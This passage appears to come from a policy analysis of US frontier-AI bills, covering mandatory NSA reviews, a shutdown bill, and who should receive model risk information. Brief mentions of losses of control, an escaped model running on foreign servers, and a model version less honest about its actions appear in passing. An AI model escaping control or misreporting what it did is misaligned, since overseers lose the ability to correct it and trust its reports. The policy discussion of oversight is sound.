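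The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would require developers to show the NSA their models, safety tests and deployment plans before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend this by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model, although they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This is closer to a power to stop a release than anything in the FRONTIER Act's ordinary procedures. But the bill relies on a single agency that already reviews models under secret criteria, and the public would find it hard to tell whether the agency had reviewed a model well.

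Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act shows why it matters which systems and incidents a law covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million from outside users in the previous year. Companies would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. As written, the bill apparently wouldn't cover that break-in, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and models that nobody outside the company can use.

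### Parties with a particular stake

The FRONTIER Act gives a hospital that relies on a frontier model no more information than it gives someone who has never used one. Some outsiders could make good use of more information, but their needs vary greatly.

People who defend critical computer systems need time to prepare for a new model. If the model can break into the software that runs hospital scanners, hospitals need the fix before attackers get the model. But if 6,000 hospitals knew the details of the flaw and each had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them, a leak would be practically certain. If only the twelve companies that make the software knew, the chance would be about 6% (1 − 0.995¹²). The software makers should therefore get the details, and the hospitals should get a date on which to expect an urgent update.

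Large companies are more likely to get early information if developers or officials choose informally whom to tell. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes this point about the federal review framework, which the large developers have read and open-source developers mostly haven't. Early access to models raises the same problem, since the government chose recipients from developers' customer lists. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already helps protect water systems and hospitals, could instead choose defenders by what they protect. Gottheimer wants Congress to make sure the agency has the staff and money to help these defenders.

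Business customers mainly need to know what might make a model unavailable or unreliable. A law firm that builds its services on a model would want to know which test results would make the developer withdraw it, how much notice customers would get, and whether a new version is less honest about what it has done. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act also binds anyone who knowingly helps the developer continue the restricted activity, which might include a customer that kept using a suspended model. Penalties run up to $10 million a day.

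Large customers can negotiate for this information, but a small clinic can't. Anyone with a credit card can become a customer, so information shared with all customers wouldn't stay secret. Most of what customers need is harmless enough to publish, so developers should usually publish it.

An insurer needs to know whether many of its customers could have the same accident at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 hospitals for $2 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a major AI failure in any year. It should expect to pay about $20 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of paying more than $40 million in a year is well below 1%. If all the hospitals depend on one model and fail together, the average is still $20 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $2 billion.

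To tell these situations apart, the insurer needs to know which models its customers use and what caused earlier incidents. The FRONTIER Act's yearly totals wouldn't help much, because they leave out the developers' names. A regulator could give licensed insurers the causes of past incidents, including near misses, once the developer had fixed the problem. An insurer that covers the developer itself can ask for the verifier's full report before selling a policy, and the bill doesn't seem to prevent the developer from sharing it.

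Investors have weaker grounds for special access and should get information when the public does. They need to know whether a model might never reach the market, or whether safeguards will cost more than expected. But investors who learned this early could trade on it at other people's expense, and they might press the company to release a model it had doubts about.

Legislators need enough evidence to tell whether a law is working. The FRONTIER Act would send congressional committees every emergency order, along with any technical assessment, which may include a classified annex. For ordinary incidents, though, Congress would get only anonymised totals once a year. If the report listed nine losses of control, legislators couldn't tell whether they all happened at the same company. A confidential annex naming the companies would solve this.

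Voters decide which legislators qualify, but legislators' access also depends on which party has the majority. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats gain subpoena power in January. It also quotes Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who complained that its chairman had kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive. A law that sends documents to named committees should say that members of both parties can read them.

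Foreign governments need to know about dangers that could reach their own citizens. The European Commission can demand this information from developers because they want to sell in its market, but a country with a smaller market has less leverage. The FRONTIER Act does not give foreign governments this information, so American officials would decide whom to tell. They would naturally start with allies, which makes sense for details of safeguards but may not for an escaped model. If a model were running on servers in a rival country, the government there might be the only one able to switch them off. It would need to know where the model was and how to recognise it, but not how the developer built it.

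Developers shouldn't decide which of these parties qualify, because they have reasons to favour good customers and avoid critics. A regulator could publish and apply the rules for access, based on whether a party could use the information to prevent harm and keep it safe. The developer could object, and rejected applicants would get reasons and a chance to appeal. A small firm that writes software for water pumps would then qualify ahead of a bank that merely spends a lot on AI.
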